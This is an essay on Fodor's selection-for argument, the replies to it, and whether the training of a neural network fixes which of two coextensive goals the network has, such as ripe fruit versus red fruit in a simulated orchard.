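# Fodor's selection-for problem and whether training fixes determinate goals

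## What selection and training are supposed to explain

The selection-for problem comes from Jerry Fodor's *Against Darwinism*, which argued that natural selection cannot distinguish between two traits that always occur together, so an animal's evolutionary history cannot settle what its behaviour is for. His example was a frog that snaps at flies. If every fly in the pond is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly, a frog that goes after flies will eat the same meals and leave the same number of descendants as a frog that goes after small dark moving things. The same kind of question arises for artificial neural networks. Training adjusts a network until it scores well, and two different goals may earn the same score in every situation that the training contains. Does the network then have one of those goals and not the other, and if so, what makes that true?

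### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers took their frog example from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). The experimenters recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve while moving objects in front of its eye. One group of fibres responded best to small dark objects that moved against their background. These fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass. They responded strongly when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together. Lettvin and colleagues report that frogs feed in a matching way. A frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it will leap at anything the size of an insect or a worm that moves like one.

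That includes BBs, the small round pellets that people fire from air guns. Frogs swallow them readily, and Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, remarks that a heavy enough dose could sink a frog. Most people would say that a frog with a pellet in its stomach has made a mistake. But a mistake is a failure to get something, so whoever calls the snap a mistake has already taken a view about what the frog was after. Different views give different verdicts on the same mouthful:

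| What the snap is for | A fly | An edible moth | A pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching flies | success | mistake | mistake |
| Catching food | success | success | mistake |
| Catching small dark moving things | success | success | success |

Philosophers call what a mental or internal state is about its content. The belief that today is sunny has the content that today is sunny, which determines what weather would make the belief true. Goals and desires also have content: the content of a desire for chocolate determines what would satisfy it. A state misrepresents when its content does not match the world. A belief can do this because it keeps its content even when it is false, but some things that carry information cannot. Roche and Sober give an example from the philosopher Paul Grice in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*: if certain spots mean measles, then the patient has measles,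 and if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots never meant it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why the simplest causal theory of content cannot account for error. On that theory, a state is about whatever causes it. If a pellet sets off the frog's nerve signal, the signal therefore means "fly or pellet", and its response to the pellet counts as correct. Fodor calls this the disjunction problem, after the "or". A theory of content has to exclude some causes, and it needs a principled reason for excluding those and not others.

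Allen shows that the frog's ancestry does not settle whether its signal means "food" or "food or BB", even though its ancestors' environment contained no BBs. He imagines two frogs with identical wiring, one that lived before BBs existed and a descendant that is the first of its line to meet one. In the ancestor's pond, signals with these two meanings would have triggered the tongue on exactly the same occasions, so the ancestor's success in feeding itself fits both readings.

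### Coextensive properties

Two properties are coextensive when they belong to exactly the same things. Bealer's example in *Intensional entities* is having a heart and having a kidney, which are different properties even though, at least among vertebrates, every well-formed creature with either has the other. Suppose a vet is holding a cat while the vet's four-year-old son, who has heard of hearts but never of kidneys, watches. The sentence "The vet is holding a creature with a heart" is true, and it stays true if we replace "heart" with "kidney". "The boy believes that the vet is holding a creature with a heart" is also true, but the same replacement may make it false.

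A sentence frame is an extensional context if it allows the swap, and an intensional context if the swap can change the truth of the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* lists "it is known that", "it is necessary that" and "it is astonishing that" among the intensional ones. "Intensional" is easily confused with "intentional", which philosophers apply to states that are about something. Fodor found it hard to imagine a less fortunate pair of terms. The two overlap, because reports of what somebody believes, wants or is trying to do usually create intensional contexts.

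"The frog swallowed a fly" is extensional, so if the fly was also the only small dark moving thing in reach, then the frog swallowed the only small dark moving thing in reach. "The frog was trying to catch a fly" doesn't similarly imply that the frog was trying to catch the only small dark moving thing in reach. Fodor's argument depends on treating "selected for catching flies" as non-extensional, like "trying to catch flies", while treating the statement that some frogs left more offspring than others as extensional.

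It also matters how far the coincidence extends. Flies and small dark moving things coincide, if at all, only in one pond, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Fodor's assumption is unrealistic even there. When the coincidence is local, a separating case exists somewhere, that is, a situation in which the two aims require different actions. The pellet is such a case for the frog. Hearts and kidneys coincide in all vertebrates, though evolution might have gone differently. Equilateral and equiangular triangles coincide necessarily, so no separating case could ever arise for them.

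### Content from a history of selection

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which content depends on functions. On the usual account, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and breed, and this is why there are hearts now. A heart can have this function and fail to perform it, which is why we call a heart that cannot pump diseased. Teleosemantics applies the same reasoning to states inside an animal. On the basic version, selection preserved a kind of state because earlier states of that kind tracked or brought about a certain thing. A state of that kind is about that thing, and it misrepresents when it occurs without it. The theory thus promises to count only some of a state's actual causes as correct, which the simple causal theory could not do. Its defenders disagree about whether the correct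 cause in the frog's case is flies, frog food or small dark moving things, but they agree that the answer is to be found in the history of selection.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recounts the best-known objection to this reliance on history, which concerns Swampman, an imaginary creature that is physically indistinguishable from an ordinary person but has no evolutionary past. On the classical version of the theory, nothing in Swampman's head is about anything, which many readers find hard to accept. The paper also argues that the functions relevant to content need not come from biological evolution, since learning and design can supply them too. Several founders of teleosemantics made room for learning from the beginning, which allows the theory to apply to machines.

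### How a network is trained

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function. It turns an input, such as a passage of text or the picture on a game screen, into an output, such as a guess at the next word or a move in the game. The output depends on the network's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the parts after it. A large language model has billions of them. The weights start out largely random, so the output is useless at first. Training changes them little by little, using a number that measures how well the network is doing.

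In the first stage of training a language model, this number is a loss, and training adjusts the model to lower it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of a model that receives the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* without its last word, "way". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so a probability of 0.5 for "way" means a loss of about 0.69, and 0.9 means about 0.11.

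The training program does this for a batch of examples at a time and takes the average. It then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss, and how steeply. These slopes together make up the gradient. Every parameter then moves a small step downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The program repeats this procedure with new batches, often many thousands of times, in a process called gradient descent. The training distribution is the range of situations the batches come from, together with how often each situation occurs.

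Often there is no correct answer for the network to copy, only better and worse results. Engineers then use a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. The network acts, a scoring procedure assigns the reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more probable. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes how this works for chatbots. Human reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

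Training produces a policy, which is the rule, encoded in the network's final parameters, that turns its observations into actions. A network that learned to play a game by reward can keep playing after the score is switched off. No individual parameter specifies its goal. Any goal it has depends on how the network works as a whole, or on how it came to be arranged that way.

The feedback is the part of this process that looks like selection, because ways of responding persist or fade depending on their results, as inherited traits do. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) takes the comparison further by treating the random starting weights as an abundant supply of variation, from which gradient descent amplifies the patterns that reduce error. That is a stretch, since the usual procedure trains a single network and nothing in it reproduces. But reproduction may not be essential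 to selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Justin Garson has proposed that it should be enough for some things to persist while others do not.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial difference is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights toward lower loss. They do not think this matters for teleosemantics, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They seem right that this difference does not matter. The program calculates the direction of each step from the loss on the batch and the current network, and what the engineers wanted affects the calculation only through the loss. This does not settle whether the resulting goal is as clear as they suppose.

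Williams shows what a teleosemantic reading of training would achieve if it worked. Suppose Poland moved its capital and a language model kept answering "Warsaw" when asked for it. Williams argues that if the model had only learned to predict text, its task is to produce probable continuations, and "Warsaw" is still a success because most human writing has not changed. If its training also rewarded answers that people found helpful and honest, its task can include getting the facts right, and the same answer is a failure. Training history would thus settle what counts as success for the model, as ancestral selection was meant to do for the frog. But this assumes that the correctness of the answers drove the adjustments, rather than something that merely accompanied correctness, and Fodor's argument casts doubt on assumptions of that kind.

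### Three questions

A network might learn to pick fruit very well in a simulated orchard where all the ripe fruit, and no other fruit, is red. Asking whether its goal is ripe fruit or red fruit combines three questions.

One question is whether we can tell if the network's goal is to pick ripe fruit or red fruit. An engineer might show it a ripe green fruit, or examine its internals to find what triggers picking. Another question is whether the training history determines the goal. Two networks might start from different random parameters, go through the same orchard with the same rewards, and then respond differently to the green fruit. In that case the rewards did not determine the goal, although each network might still have a definite one. A third question is whether there is any fact about which goal the network has. Perhaps nothing about the network, its past or its workings makes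 "ripe" the right description and "red" the wrong one.

Philosophers call a question underdetermined when the evidence or the history fits more than one answer, though one may still be right, and indeterminate when there is no right answer. Roche and Sober draw a similar distinction for the frog, between what makes a neural state have one content and what counts as evidence that it does, and they address only the evidence.

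Some researchers doubt that there is always a fact about what goals an AI system has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make the more limited claim that several attributions of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour in all the situations we care about, and that there may be no "ground truth" about which of them is correct. For example, when a man says he left his keycard at home, there may be no right answer about whether he believes it is on the bed, in the bedroom, or on some flat surface. The example is persuasive because the differences between these answers matter so little. It is less clear that it carries over to the orchard, where the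 two descriptions of the goal imply different behaviour towards a green fruit. In any case, an engineer might identify the network's goal even if its training history did not determine that goal, or might fail to identify a goal that the network does have.

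## Fodor's argument that selection cannot choose between coextensive traits

Fodor first used the frog against theories of content, arguing in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that natural selection cannot make the frog's snap about one thing rather than another when the two always occur together. Between 2007 and 2010 he extended the argument to biology and concluded that the theory of natural selection itself was flawed. The two arguments share several premises, but one can fail even if the other succeeds.

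### The frog argument of 1990

Suppose that the flies in a pond are the only small dark moving things there. One biologist describes a frog's snapping mechanism as a device for catching flies, and another describes it as a device for catching small dark moving things. They agree on how many flies the frog eats and how many tadpoles to expect. Fodor argues that selection depends on the size of the frog's catch, which is the same under either description. Anyone who thinks the history of selection makes the snap a snap at flies therefore needs a reason other than the size of the catch to prefer that description.

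The two biologists are describing a single mechanism. In later versions Fodor also writes of two kinds of frog, one that snaps only at flies and one that snaps at flies or pellets. These frogs would differ physically even in a pond without pellets, and they would behave differently once a pellet appeared. Selection in that pond would not favour either kind, because both would catch the same number of flies, but each frog could still have a definite target. The single-mechanism case is harder, because the biologists could agree about every nerve in the frog and still disagree about what the snap is for.

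The disjunction problem arises for a person's concept of a dog as well as for the frog. A cat seen on a dark night sometimes brings the concept to mind, so a simple causal theory has to count the cat as a correct case. The usual remedy is to let the concept's content be fixed only on favourable occasions, when only dogs bring it to mind. On other occasions, different things can bring it to mind, and applying the concept to them counts as an error. It is hard to identify the favourable occasions without defining them as the ones on which people apply the concept correctly.

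Teleosemantics looks for the facts that fix a concept's meaning in the history of selection. The philosopher Fred Dretske looked for them in the period when a person learns the concept. Fodor objected that lessons are finite. Suppose a pupil learns the word "dog" from real dogs and never meets a cat on a dark night during the lessons, but would have called such a cat a dog. On a causal theory, what would have caused the pupil to use the word matters as well as what did, so the lessons fit "dog or cat on a dark night" as well as they fit "dog". If the pupil would not have called the cat a dog during the lessons, Fodor saw no reason why the pupil should do so afterwards, and then the theory leaves no room for error. This second half of the objection is weaker, since a pupil may grow careless once the lessons end. The first half applies to any finite course of instruction, including the training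 of a network. A defender of the theory could add that the teacher would have corrected the pupil, but that relies on what the teacher meant by "dog", and the theory was supposed to explain how anyone can mean anything.

Fodor thought that evolution could solve the disjunction problem no better than a teacher could. Shapiro (1992), in *Darwin and Disjunction*, quotes him as saying that "piling on the teleology just doesn't help with the disjunction problem". Fodor's reason, given in 1990, was that the phrase "was selected for representing things as F" creates an extensional context. If that is right, a history of selection for representing things as flies is equally a history of selection for representing them as small dark moving things. Shapiro rejects this claim, arguing that a state solves a problem of survival only under some descriptions. Foraging theory, which predicts what animals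 will hunt and eat, depends on such descriptions for its generalizations.

By 2008 Fodor had come to agree with Shapiro that "selected for" is intensional, but he still denied that selection could fix content.

### The premises of the wider argument

The later argument relies on the distinction between selection of a trait and selection for a trait. There is selection of a trait when it spreads because successful organisms have it, even if it played no part in their success. Selection for a trait requires that the trait itself caused the success. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, illustrates the distinction with hearts, an example Fodor also used. In a population, some organisms have hearts, which pump blood and make thumping noises, while the rest have no hearts and do neither. Some generations later, every organism has a heart. Pumping and thumping both spread,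 so there was selection of both. Sober, like most biologists, would say that there was selection for pumping only.

For Fodor, this creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to derive content from evolution. If natural selection is only selection of traits, it cannot distinguish a heart's pumping from its thumping, or a frog's snapping at flies from its snapping at small dark moving things. If it is selection for traits, it can distinguish them, but then the theory explains one intensional notion, content, by another whose intensionality still has to be explained.

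Fodor argued that nobody can do this. He set out his reasons in *Against Darwinism*, in a 2007 essay for the London Review of Books, and in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), a book that he wrote with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. The argument has five premises:

1. To explain why a population has a trait, the theory of natural selection needs the notion of selection for that trait. "Selected for" is intensional, so there can be selection for one of two coextensive traits and not for the other.
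2. When two traits are coextensive, the difference between selection for one and selection for the other depends on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise.
3. Only the intentions of a selector, or laws of selection, could make those counterfactuals true.
4. Natural selection has no intentions.
5. There are very probably no laws of selection, because the effect of a trait on fitness (an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing) depends too much on context.

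Fodor concluded that the theory of natural selection cannot explain why populations have the traits they have. He accepted that species evolve and share ancestors, but disputed the claim that natural selection is the mechanism.

The frog illustrates the second premise. Saying that there was selection for snapping at flies means that the snappers prospered in the actual pond, where the small dark things were mostly flies, and would not have prospered in a similar pond where most of them were pellets. Fodor admits that he leaves "similar" largely unexplained, but some ponds must be excluded. If pellets were nutritious, frogs that snapped at both would do better than frogs that snapped only at flies, and we would learn nothing about real frogs from this. Fodor's argument needs only the claim that a theory that cannot determine which counterfactuals are true cannot determine which trait was selected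 for. He does not make the stronger claim that selection for a trait consists in the counterfactuals.

Fodor says he cannot prove the third premise, that intentions and laws exhaust the options, though he would bet moderate sums on it. In a footnote about a toy that sorts balls, he considers another candidate, the structure of the mechanism that does the selecting.

### Granny, the architect and Mother Nature

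Fodor's example of a selector with intentions is Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell on market day. She keeps the flowers that will fetch the best prices, and these happen to be the ones with the most elaborate roots. Granny still selects for price and not for roots. She may not know about the roots, or she may know and not care. Because she intends to get the best prices, she would keep zinnias with short roots if buyers began to prefer them. Granny need not be conscious, and Fodor allows that she could be a robot, so long as she sorts the flowers with an end in view.

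In the 2007 essay, Fodor makes a similar point about architecture, using an example from a 1979 paper by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who criticized colleagues for treating every trait as an adaptation. A dome that rests on arches leaves roughly triangular spaces where the arches meet, which Gould and Lewontin call spandrels. These spaces are a by-product of the design, though in St Mark's in Venice they are so finely decorated that a visitor might suppose the builders put up the arches to have somewhere to paint. A building has spandrels if and only if it has a dome on arches, so the two features are coextensive. Fodor asks what makes it true that the builders chose the arches and got the spandrels along with them, and answers that an architect thought about the design and wanted arches to hold up the dome. He then imagines cathedrals that grow in the wild, and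 asks whether they would have spandrels because of selection for arches or arches because of selection for spandrels.

Darwin modelled natural selection on the work of breeders. Lewontin, writing in The New York Review of Books, calls "natural selection" the most famous example of a metaphor that has misled scientists, and quotes Darwin's description of it as "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation. Fodor thinks biologists who talk of Mother Nature or selfish genes rely on the same metaphor to distinguish selection for one trait from selection for another. If the metaphor were literally true, Mother Nature could intend to select for a trait and fail. Fodor sees no more reason to believe in Mother Nature than in a "Granny Gravity" who wants falling objects to accelerate at a certain rate.

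Few of Fodor's critics dispute that natural selection is mindless, and Sober accepts it outright. The claim that intention settled the earlier cases is more doubtful. Fodor's own summary of Gould and Lewontin gives a different reason for treating the arches as primary. Domes fall down without them, which would be true even if no one had designed the cathedral.

The same doubt arises about an experiment that Fodor describes. Over forty years and about thirty generations, researchers bred silver foxes for tameness. The tame foxes also tended to have floppy ears, short curly tails and patches of white fur, as many other domestic animals do. Fodor says that curly tails do nothing for a fox's fitness and are merely linked to tameness. In a letter to the London Review of Books, the philosopher Tim Lewens replied that Fodor makes this judgement about fitness without referring to what the breeders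 wanted, so the same kind of judgement makes sense for wild foxes. Fodor answered that a linkage between traits is a fact about the inside of the animal, whereas the theory he was attacking explains traits by the environment. This narrows his target considerably, because many biologists would use both in their explanations.

### Why Fodor doubts that there are laws of selection

Laws could distinguish between coextensive traits, as intentions can, because a law covers possible situations as well as actual ones. If it were a law that creatures with one trait outcompete creatures with another, we could infer what would happen if the first trait occurred without the traits that usually accompany it.

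Fodor thinks that no such laws exist because the value of a trait varies so much with circumstances. Being green helps an animal if its background is green, but even matching the background may do harm if it makes the animal as hard for mates to find as for predators. Scientists often deal with exceptions by adding "other things being equal", but Fodor argues that this only works when a real regularity lies beneath the exceptions. He sees none in the competition between large and small animals. The world contains vast numbers of both, so he finds no more reason to say that it is better to be large than that it is better to be small. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, with all their traits bundled together, whereas an experimenter can vary one trait and hold the others fixed.

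Fodor offers historical narratives in place of laws. For example, Napoleon may have lost at Waterloo because days of rain had left the ground too muddy for his cavalry to charge, even though no law connects mud with defeat. Fodor thinks explanations in terms of adaptation are similar and often perfectly good, but they do not support counterfactuals. Knowing that small mammals outlasted the dinosaurs does not settle whether there was selection for being small, because different stories are plausible in hindsight. Perhaps small animals would have won anyway by stealing dinosaurs' eggs. Or perhaps they won because a meteor changed the climate and they tolerated the change better, in which case there was selection for their tolerance and not their size.

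Sober answers that dependence on context does not rule out laws. The gravitational force on the earth depends on the masses and distances of the sun, the moon and everything else, yet there is still a law of gravity. The paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong* replies that this law refers only to masses and distances, and would be the same if there were no moon. A law of selection, the book argues, would need a separate term for every kind of creature and every kind of environment, and Central Park alone reportedly has more than ten thousand species. The book concedes that the question is empirical and that it has not proved its answer.

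Sober also offers an example of a law, a simplified version of a model that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Suppose that mating is random, that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and that some parents produce only sons while others produce only daughters. If there are more males than females, there will be selection for producing daughters, because parents of daughters can expect more grandchildren. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if 60 males and 40 females have 120 offspring, the males average two each and the females three. The model also predicts what would happen in populations that never existed, which is what Fodor asked of a law. Sober replies to the objection that the model is mathematics and not an empirical discovery by saying that the argument required only generalizations that support counterfactuals. The model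 refutes the claim that there are no such generalizations about selection for traits, though it does not supply one for frogs' tongues.

Sober's other objection is more damaging because it does not depend on finding any laws. Fodor allows that mud caused Napoleon's defeat even if there is no law about mud and battles. Similarly, pumping blood could have caused certain animals to survive, and thumping could have played no part, even if there are no laws about pumping and survival. If particular causes can operate without such laws, then intentions and laws are not the only options, and the third premise is false.

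### White, or the colour of the surroundings

Fodor's polar bear example drew the most replies. In the Arctic, the white bears are the ones that match their surroundings. Fodor wrote in 2007 that he could not tell whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings, and that no version of the theory he knew of settled the question.

In a letter to the London Review of Books, the philosopher Simon Blackburn treated the answer as easy, pointing to mountain hares and ptarmigan, which change colour with the seasons. Whiteness helps animals like these only where it camouflages them, while camouflage helps them wherever they live. Fodor replied that this was evidence for human observers, and that mountain hares played no part in the history that made polar bears white. He was asking how selection among the bears, in the one environment where they lived, could have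 been for matching their surroundings and not for whiteness, rather than how anyone could know which it was.

Lewens proposed an experiment in which someone dyes polar bears green. If green bears do just as well as white ones, there was no selection for whiteness, and the white colour may have accompanied some useful trait such as warm fur. If they do worse, there is selection both for being white and for matching the surroundings, since a green bear in the snow has neither trait. Lewens saw no need to choose between the two traits, because a polar bear is camouflaged by being white.

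The biologist Jerry Coyne and the philosopher Philip Kitcher made a similar argument. They imagined that, by chance, all the bears with the helpful mutation, and no others, were born on a Thursday. Nobody would infer selection for being born on a Thursday. Whiteness and camouflage both help explain how pale bears crept up on seals and left more cubs, but their day of birth does not. Biologists can therefore draw the distinctions that matter to them, even if they cannot draw every distinction a philosopher might think of.

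Fodor answered with the example of a peahen choosing a mate. If every big tail she has met is colourful, and every colourful tail is big, we cannot tell from her choices which property attracts her, and anyone who studies animal behaviour would want to know. This is a better example than his bear. A bear matches the snow by being white, so it makes little sense to ask whether selection favoured the whiteness or the match. A tail's size and colour are separate features, and a peahen could respond to either.

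He also denied that he had called the story about the seals incoherent. In his view, the trouble begins only when a biologist adds that the bears were selected for being white. For any trait X that coincided with whiteness in the bears' actual environment, the theory fits "selected for being white" and "selected for being X" equally well. Fodor's complaint is that the theory does not imply which trait mattered, even if the answer is obvious to a biologist. Whether he is right depends on what the theory contains. According to *What Darwin Got Wrong*, natural selection can respond only to correlations between traits and fitness, and coextensive traits have identical correlations with fitness. Sober holds that the theory is also about causes, so it can distinguish whiteness, which helps a bear catch seals, from a coextensive trait that does not, such as being born on a Thursday.

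### Three conclusions that readers drew

The participants quarrelled partly because they disagreed about what the argument was supposed to prove. The most modest conclusion is that we cannot infer "these animals were selected for the trait" from "these animals have the trait and were selected". Sober notes that the book at one point calls this its main argument. He agrees that the inference is invalid, but says that biologists do not make it. They have long known that a single gene can have two effects, one useful and one harmful, and that selection for the useful effect spreads both. They also know that a gene can spread because it sits close to a useful gene on the same chromosome, which they call genetic hitchhiking.

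Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also draw a bolder conclusion, that there can be no general theory of selection for traits. *What Darwin Got Wrong* accepts that polar bears may be white partly because white bears were harder to see, in reply to the philosopher David Papineau, who had accused Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini of denying it. But they assign such explanations to natural history, which traces one chain of causes at a time. They argue that these histories share only the fact that something about the creatures or their surroundings made some of them flourish, which is too obvious to count as a theory. Sober objects that most scientific work lies between a single history and a theory of everything. Biologists have theories of sex ratios, foraging and cooperation, each of which specifies when there will be selection for certain traits.

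The most radical conclusion is that there is no fact about which of two coextensive traits was selected for. Sober reads the book as arguing that claims of selection for pumping and not for thumping are all untrue, not merely that we can't know whether they are true. The philosopher Ned Block, writing with Kitcher, also took Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini to deny that there is a fact about which of two correlated traits causes reproductive success.

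In a recorded discussion with Sober in March 2010, Fodor rejected this reading and insisted that the book said the opposite. According to Sober, Fodor said its main thesis was that there cannot be a theory about selection for traits. In the paperback replies, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call the no-fact view "preposterous". They say there is a fact about which traits cause fitness, and that scientists can often discover it by removing one trait and keeping the other. They think the theory of natural selection is at fault because it fails to account for this real difference.

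Fodor's writings are not entirely consistent on this point. *Against Darwinism* says of selection for traits that "there very likely isn't any such thing". But in a letter that the London Review of Books printed in January 2008, Fodor denied having argued that there was no correct answer about the polar bear, and said that the two hypotheses could be told apart in a setting where the traits separate. These statements are consistent only if a trait can cause reproductive success without being selected for. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini do distinguish the two. They reject Sober's view that selection for a trait just is that trait's causing reproductive success, arguing that the theory is supposed to use the second to explain the first. But if the two are different, the facts about causes that the book accepts do not show that there are also facts about selection for traits, and Sober's view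 is more reasonable than Fodor allowed.

Fodor argued that selection, as evolutionary theory describes it, does not determine which of two coextensive traits made the difference. He did not deny that there is an answer, and he thought biologists can often find it. Concluding that a frog or a trained network has no definite goal therefore requires a further argument.

### The argument about content without the argument about biology

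If Sober is right that selection for a trait is an ordinary causal matter, biologists can say that hearts spread because they pumped blood, and the argument against Darwinism fails. The argument about content may still succeed. Fodor points out that *Against Darwinism* makes two parallel arguments, one from the intensionality of "selected for" and the other from that of mental states. The second begins from the fact that beliefs and desires can differ in content even when they have the same effects.

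Suppose two parents feed and protect their children equally well, but one cares about the children and the other cares only about passing on genes. If these two desires led to the same behaviour in every situation our ancestors met, they contributed equally to survival. We could learn from a complete causal history that feeding and protecting children caused the parents' success, but not which desire lay behind the feeding.

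The same intention can also have different effects on fitness. In Fodor's version of the nursery rhyme, Jack and Jill both go up a hill to fetch water, but only Jack falls and breaks his crown. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that one accident hardly matters, since content depends on the effects that preserved a kind of state over many generations. This reply answers the Jack and Jill case, but not the case of the two parents, whose desires had the same effects throughout.

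Some defences of Darwin make matters worse for teleosemantics. In their letter to the London Review of Books, Coyne and Kitcher describe selection for traits as largely a philosopher's invention, which philosophers of mind have used to explain how psychological states get their content. They call the attempt to make it discriminate finely among all traits "a mug's game". Biologists can do without such fine distinctions, because they lose nothing by crediting both whiteness and camouflage with an animal's success. But a theory of content needs them. If it credits the frog's success to both flies and small dark moving things, it doesn't determine what the frog's signal is about, or when the frog has made a mistake.

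Sober's account helps teleosemantics because it gives a definite sense in which one trait rather than another made the difference. But a causal test separates two properties by removing one and keeping the other, which is impossible when the properties necessarily coincide. Equilateral triangles are necessarily equiangular, for example, yet a student can believe that a triangle is equilateral without believing that it is equiangular. Even Fodor's own causal theory of content has to appeal to the internal structure of thoughts to tell such beliefs apart. These pairs matter less for goals, because two goals that could never require different actions would lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation. A causal account of selection is most likely to distinguish properties that coincide only locally, such as being a fly and being a small dark moving thing.

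## Selection for a trait as a causal fact

Several of Fodor's critics replied with a causal definition of selection for a trait that Elliott Sober had given in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), before Fodor made his argument. On this definition, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully. Selection of a trait requires only that its bearers are fitter on average than the rest. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), Sober points out that only the definition of "selection for" mentions causes, and argues that this is why "selected for" is intensional.

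Suppose a seal flees because it sees a brown bear coming across the snow, and this bear happens to be the only one born on a Friday. "The brown bear's approach made the seal flee" stays true if we call the animal the Friday-born bear instead, but "The bear's being brown made the seal flee" becomes false if we replace "brown" with "born on a Friday". Statements about which property of a thing had an effect are therefore intensional, even when they aren't about anyone's thoughts. Fodor had complained that the intensionality of "selected for" still needs explaining. Sober explains it with a notion of cause that every science uses.

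### A toy that sorts balls

Sober illustrated the definition with a toy that contains coloured balls and a stack of disks with holes in them. The holes get smaller from the top disk to the bottom one. The red balls are the largest, the yellow are smaller and the green are the smallest. If you turn the toy upside down and shake it, all the balls collect at one end. If you then turn it the right way up and shake it again, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow stop in the middle and the green reach the bottom.

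In this batch, the green balls are the smallest, so there was selection of both greenness and smallness. Sober says there was selection for smallness only, because a ball falls through a hole if it is narrower than the hole, whatever its colour. The example threatens Fodor's third premise, that only intentions or laws of selection could settle which of two coextensive traits mattered. The toy has no intentions, and we don't need a law of selection to know that a small red ball would have fallen through.

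Fodor addresses this threat in a note to *Against Darwinism*, where he describes a simpler device, a filter with round holes that receives round red marbles and square marbles of other colours. He accepts that a round green marble would have gone through. He considers whether some very local law about such machines makes that true, but finds the idea forced. In his view, the structure of the mechanism makes it true, since the filter can let only round things through.

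This is a large concession. Sober asks why nature shouldn't contain mechanisms that do the same job. He notes that Fodor seems to believe in them, because Fodor goes on to say that the facts about selection will be as varied as "the mechanisms that do the selecting". If such mechanisms exist, intentions and laws are not the only options, and the third premise is false.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued, however, that we can tell what the toy sorts for only because we know how it works inside. Evolutionary theory, as they understood it, explains traits by an animal's surroundings, so the toy does not show how that theory could draw the distinction. Sober answers that the inside of the toy matters only in relation to the balls. Whether a ball passes through depends on its size relative to the holes, just as an animal's success depends on how its traits fit its environment. This seems right,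 but Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini have a point about where the information comes from. A general theory of selection doesn't include the sizes of the holes. Someone has to measure them, which in biology means studying particular animals in particular places.

Fodor also objected that Darwinian selection involves competition, whereas the filter would treat a single marble exactly as it treats a hundred. This is true, and whether a trait spreads does depend on how its bearers do compared with their rivals. But that comparison doesn't determine whether an animal was killed because of its colour or its birthday.

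Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also argued that what a sieve sorts for depends on what its user has in mind, since a cook sieving flour wants the smallest particles and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober had never denied this. He had stipulated that the aim of the game was to reach the bottom, and could have chosen staying at the top instead. In either case the balls succeed or fail because of their size. Natural selection needs no such stipulation, since success just means survival and reproduction. According to Sober, the book also contradicts itself, stating on one page that what happens to the balls does not depend on their colour and on the next that we might equally say the machine sorts for colour.

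### Hearts, whisky and missing genes

The toy is easy because we can see the holes. When the mechanism is harder to see, biologists can experiment. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves explain that we can find out whether whisky or ice makes a drinker tipsy by having the drinker try whisky without ice, then iced water. Sober applies the same method to hearts, asking how well an animal would survive if we stopped its heart from pumping but not from thumping, and how well it would survive if we muffled the thump but let the heart pump.

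Geneticists do something similar when two genes always occur together in the wild. In the laboratory, they can disable ("knock out") each gene separately while leaving the other working, and then disable both. They need the last step because either gene alone may be enough to keep an animal healthy. In that case, knocking out only one at a time would do no harm, and an experimenter who stopped there might wrongly conclude that neither gene mattered.

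Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that scientists can do all this. In the *Update for the paperback edition* of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, they reply that this is irrelevant because scientists have minds and natural selection does not. It can't run experiments, look inside an animal or ask a designer. Sober answers that the experiments reveal causes that were already operating. If muffled hearts keep animals alive, and silent pumps would have done so a million years ago, then pumping kept the ancestors alive, even though nobody was there to find out. Sober can therefore accept Fodor's premise that natural selection is mindless and deny that anything follows from it.

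Some evidence of this kind requires no experiment. Blackburn (2007), in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, one of the first letters about Fodor's essay, considers crystallins, proteins that help make up the eyeball and add a little to an animal's weight. Perhaps all vertebrates with eyes, and no others, carry this extra weight. Blackburn argues that if the weight had been the advantage, flatfish might as well have had eyes on their undersides, and people might have been blind, with lumps of crystallin in their armpits. The position of eyes makes sense only if sight was the advantage.

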